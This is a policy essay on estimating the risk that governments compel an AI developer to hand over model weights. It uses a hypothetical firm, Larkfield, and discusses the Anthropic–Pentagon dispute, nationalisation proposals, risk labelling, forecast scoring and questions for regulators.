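The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and the officers under them should decide how the military uses its tools. MeriTalk reports that after the September ruling, Emil Michael, an under secretary of defense, wrote that no private company would "insert their opinions in the chain of command". Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. But the practical case was weaker than the principle. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals the government had complained about, and that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment.

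In the preprint *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) offers another argument for state possession, which is that a government that holds the weights does not depend on a vendor's policies or finances. He is writing about openly published models, which a state can download. If those models were as good as the best private ones, as he claims, a state would have little reason to compel access.

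Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, argues from the left for a public takeover of the AI companies. He regards AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few oligarchs, calls its ownership "a sovereignty question" and wants the owners to receive nothing. He proposes using the Defense Production Act, although its requisition power expired in 1953 and the Constitution requires payment. Ackerman also objects to AI companies embedding themselves in the security state. He might therefore welcome public ownership but dislike the Pentagon holding a secret copy of the weights, an arrangement Michael might prefer.

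Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) opposes both outright nationalisation and government shareholdings. Thierer argues that competition reveals which ideas work, whereas officials who co-owned AI systems would have to choose which firms and technical approaches to support. He also fears for free speech, and prefers broad-based taxes or general regulation. This is a strong objection to level 5, but it applies less to level 4, because a developer that has handed over a copy of its weights can still compete.

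Anthropic objects to particular uses of AI. *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) describes Amodei's repeated concern about unchecked government use of AI. Amodei has called mass surveillance of Americans incompatible with democratic values and current models too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. But he does not reject state power in general. According to *AI leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's repost of an Axios story, he suggested on 30 November that Congress let the government block training or releases.

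Views of severity can also depend on who is in power. David Sacks, a White House adviser, defended the administration the day after its June order against Anthropic. In November, after the Democrats' victory, he predicted that federal approval of frontier models would lead to "a surveillance and censorship state". His positions are not strictly inconsistent, because a temporary export order differs from a permanent approval system. But a change of government could reverse many people's severity grades without changing the likelihood.

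Larkfield's rating can serve all of these readers if it gives them the same likelihood. Michael and Thierer could both accept a 5 per cent chance that the United States compels a copy. Michael might then ask for a lawful procedure to handle the transfer securely, while Thierer might ask Congress to forbid the transfer. Both would need to know who approves the order, whether a court can review it and what the state could do with the copy. The rater should state these facts beside the figures and let readers fill in the severity column themselves.

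### Keeping "low" and "unknown" apart

Germany and the EU have the same 0.7 per cent likelihood at level 4 as the Emirates, but calling both estimates "low" would hide a difference in uncertainty. The European estimate is based on published rules and a right of appeal, and its range ends at 2 per cent. The range for the Emirates extends to 8 per cent, and a single report of officials seizing a server could multiply the estimate.

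A shared label also encourages the wrong response. A low risk may need no further action, but an unknown one needs investigation, or a decision that would still be sensible if the true risk were at the top of the range. Larkfield could use "low" only when the whole range is below 3 per cent, and "unknown" when the top of the range is more than 20 times the bottom and there is no known case. By this rule, Europe's level 4 risk is low and the Emirates' is unknown. Different thresholds would also work, as long as the rater publishes them.

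Readers can easily misread labels that have no published thresholds. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimate, later found that his colleagues had understood the phrase to mean anything from a 20 to an 80 per cent chance. Under the analytic standards that US intelligence agencies adopted in 2015, such words have numerical ranges, and analysts should not put likelihood and confidence in the same sentence. In those standards, "almost no chance" means 1 to 5 per cent. That wording may suit an election forecast, but Larkfield's directors could badly misjudge a 5 per cent chance of losing their main asset if they read only the words.

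### Why the product misleads

Many risk registers rank risks by likelihood multiplied by severity. Suppose Larkfield would lose $1 billion from a long outage that has a 40 per cent chance of happening, and $40 billion from an Emirati copy with a 1 per cent chance. Both have an expected loss of $400 million. An insurer with thousands of similar policies could reasonably treat them alike, because its losses would average out. Larkfield has no such pool to average over. It could recover from the outage and improve its systems, but its loss of control over the weights would be permanent.

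Multiplying likelihood by severity also hides how uncertain the likelihood is. With the table's range of 0.1 to 8 per cent, the expected loss from an Emirati copy runs from $40 million to $3.2 billion. The calculation also requires a single severity figure, and Ackerman and Thierer could not agree even on whether it is a loss or a gain.

For irreversible losses, a developer can instead set a maximum tolerable likelihood and compare it with the top of the range. If Larkfield's board would accept a likelihood of up to 3 per cent for any one host state, the Frankfurt copy meets the limit and the Abu Dhabi copy does not, although their best estimates are identical. The board can then compare the costs of removing the Abu Dhabi copy, improving its protection and gathering better evidence. It can still use expected losses to choose between measures that meet the limit.

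### Wording that allows a later score

Later events cannot disprove a prospectus's warning that something "could" happen. The cloud analyst David Linthicum made a more specific forecast about the June export order. Fortune (2026) quoted him on 16 June as expecting Anthropic and the administration to make up within 48 hours and fall out again six weeks later. The government lifted the order two weeks after that report, and no second order of the kind is publicly known. His dates make the forecast partly checkable, but he gave no probability, and "make up" could mean a friendly meeting or the end of the controls.

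Larkfield's level 4 rating for its home state could read:

"There is a 5 per cent chance (range 1 to 13) that the US federal government will obtain a readable copy of the weights of any Larkfield model, or greater access, between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2029, through a formal order or an explicit threat. Copies taken as evidence do not count. Confidence is low. An independent auditor with access to Larkfield's legal records will settle the question on 31 December 2031. If secrecy law prevents an answer, the auditor will record the outcome as unknown."

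The two-year delay gives some gag orders time to expire. The last sentence stops a secret handover from counting as a successful forecast of "no".

One outcome is not enough to judge a forecast of a rare event, however carefully the forecast is worded. If no handover occurs, a 5 per cent forecast has a Brier score of 0.0025 and a 1 per cent forecast has 0.0001, so a rater who understated the risk looks slightly better. Across 100 similar ratings with five handovers, the average would be 0.0475 for 5 per cent forecasts and 0.0491 for 1 per cent forecasts, still a tiny difference. Regulators should therefore also score a rater's figures for levels 1 and 2, where events happen often enough to show habitual optimism or alarm within a few years.

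### Events that call for a new rating

The American elections in November gave Democrats control of Congress. They will start the new session with 56 senators and at least 259 representatives, by Lau and colleagues' count, and Larkfield's level 1 figure already includes this change. The rating should change again when committees choose their targets. It should also be revised in January 2029, when a new president takes office with a year of the period left.

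New statutes need careful reading, because many proposals would restrict models without giving the state access to them. Senators from both parties have been negotiating a power to block unsafe releases. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes a bipartisan House bill of July that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems that could cause catastrophic harm. Neither would entitle officials to a copy of a model. If either passed, the rater might still raise the estimates slightly, since the government could threaten a shutdown to obtain something else. The revised FRONTIER Act is more relevant because it would require disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build their successors, which could mean level 1 or level 3 access, depending on what auditors may examine. The Defense Production Act also needs checking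 after 11 December, when it is currently due to expire.

Among court rulings, the appeal over Anthropic's designation matters most. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) warns that the September decision may expose other domestic suppliers too. Larkfield sells to the Pentagon, so a reversal would lower its level 2 figure. A ruling on whether the Defense Production Act covers weights would change the level 4 figure more than the appeal would.

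*US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) says that Trump confirmed talks in June about federal stakes in AI developers, and that OpenAI would reportedly donate its shares. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a 50 per cent stake. The effect of a stake depends on its voting rights. Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, mentions proposals for non-voting shares, which would give the public a share of profits but no control, and for golden shares, which would give governments a veto when public safety is at risk. Such a veto would not give a government a copy of the weights. A voting majority would give the state control, but it would count as level 5 here only if the company had sold the shares under an order or threat.

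A new host state always requires a new rating, and so does a change in an existing host's position. On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, and six other Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology. A developer that rented servers from one of these companies would need to reconsider whether it could keep operating there and how much the host government still had to lose from a seizure.

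A model's new abilities can give a state a new motive to demand the weights. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but intelligence agencies would obviously want any model that could improve it. Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their strongest internal models are no longer safe to release. If developers keep such models to themselves, a state cannot buy ordinary access to them, so it becomes more likely to demand the weights.

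Some news merits a note but no change to the rating. For example, CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* describes a memo about munitions that relied on a section of the Act providing for voluntary agreements. The memo shows little more than that officials have the statute in mind.

### What lowers the likelihood

If Larkfield deleted the Abu Dhabi copy, its combined level 4 figure would fall from about 6.3 to 5.7 per cent. The drop is small because most of the risk comes from the home country, but the deletion would remove the least understood part of the risk. Deleting the Ohio backup would barely reduce the risk from an American order, since the government needs only one copy and there is another in Texas. A developer therefore gains more by removing all its copies from a country than by deleting only some of them.

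Encrypting the weights and keeping the keys outside the host state matters more, because without this every seizure in Abu Dhabi would expose Larkfield's weights. Nvidia has begun to require some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of its chips, which may help a developer notice if officials move the servers.

Agreed inspection could lower the American figure, because the government might have less need for a copy in a crisis if it could test models fully in Larkfield's building. Reducing the chance of a crisis demand from 25 to 15 per cent would lower the level 4 figure from 5.2 to 3.6 per cent. Larkfield would accept near-certain level 3 access in exchange, and the agreement should bar inspectors from removing or copying the file.

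A public commitment to contest every order would have a limited benefit. If it reduced the success rate of ordinary demands from 50 to 30 per cent, the total would fall only to 4.7 per cent, because courts and directors are more likely to give way in a crisis. It might also provoke penalties like those Anthropic faced. But it would deter weak demands and make more of them public, which would improve the evidence for later ratings.

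### Questions for a submitted rating

A regulator who receives a rating from a developer can test it with these questions:

1. Which state, which level and which dates does each figure cover? If any of the three is missing, the figure is ambiguous.
2. Do the likelihoods fall, or at least not rise, from level 1 to level 5? If not, the rater has made an error or has changed the definition of access partway through.
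3. Who holds each copy and each key, and on what date did the developer check? Missing backups and spare keys usually mean missing states.
4. Would a past demand have appeared in the records? If not, the rater has treated silence as safety.
5. What happens to the estimate with a different reference class? A rater who shows only one may have picked it for its answer.
6. How much of the risk comes from a war or other crisis? If the rater cannot say, the calculation has probably averaged away the worst case.
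7. Would someone who favours state control give the same likelihood as someone who fears it? The regulator can ask one of each to estimate it independently. A large gap suggests that views about severity have influenced the figures.
8. Who paid for the rating, and what happens if it is too high? A developer that needs approval for a foreign data centre has a reason to round down. The regulator should declare its own interest too if it belongs to a state that the rating covers.
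9. Which event would change the estimate, and by how much? A rater who can name none has probably copied the figure from last year.
10. When and how will somebody score it? If no outcome could count against the rating, it has made no prediction.
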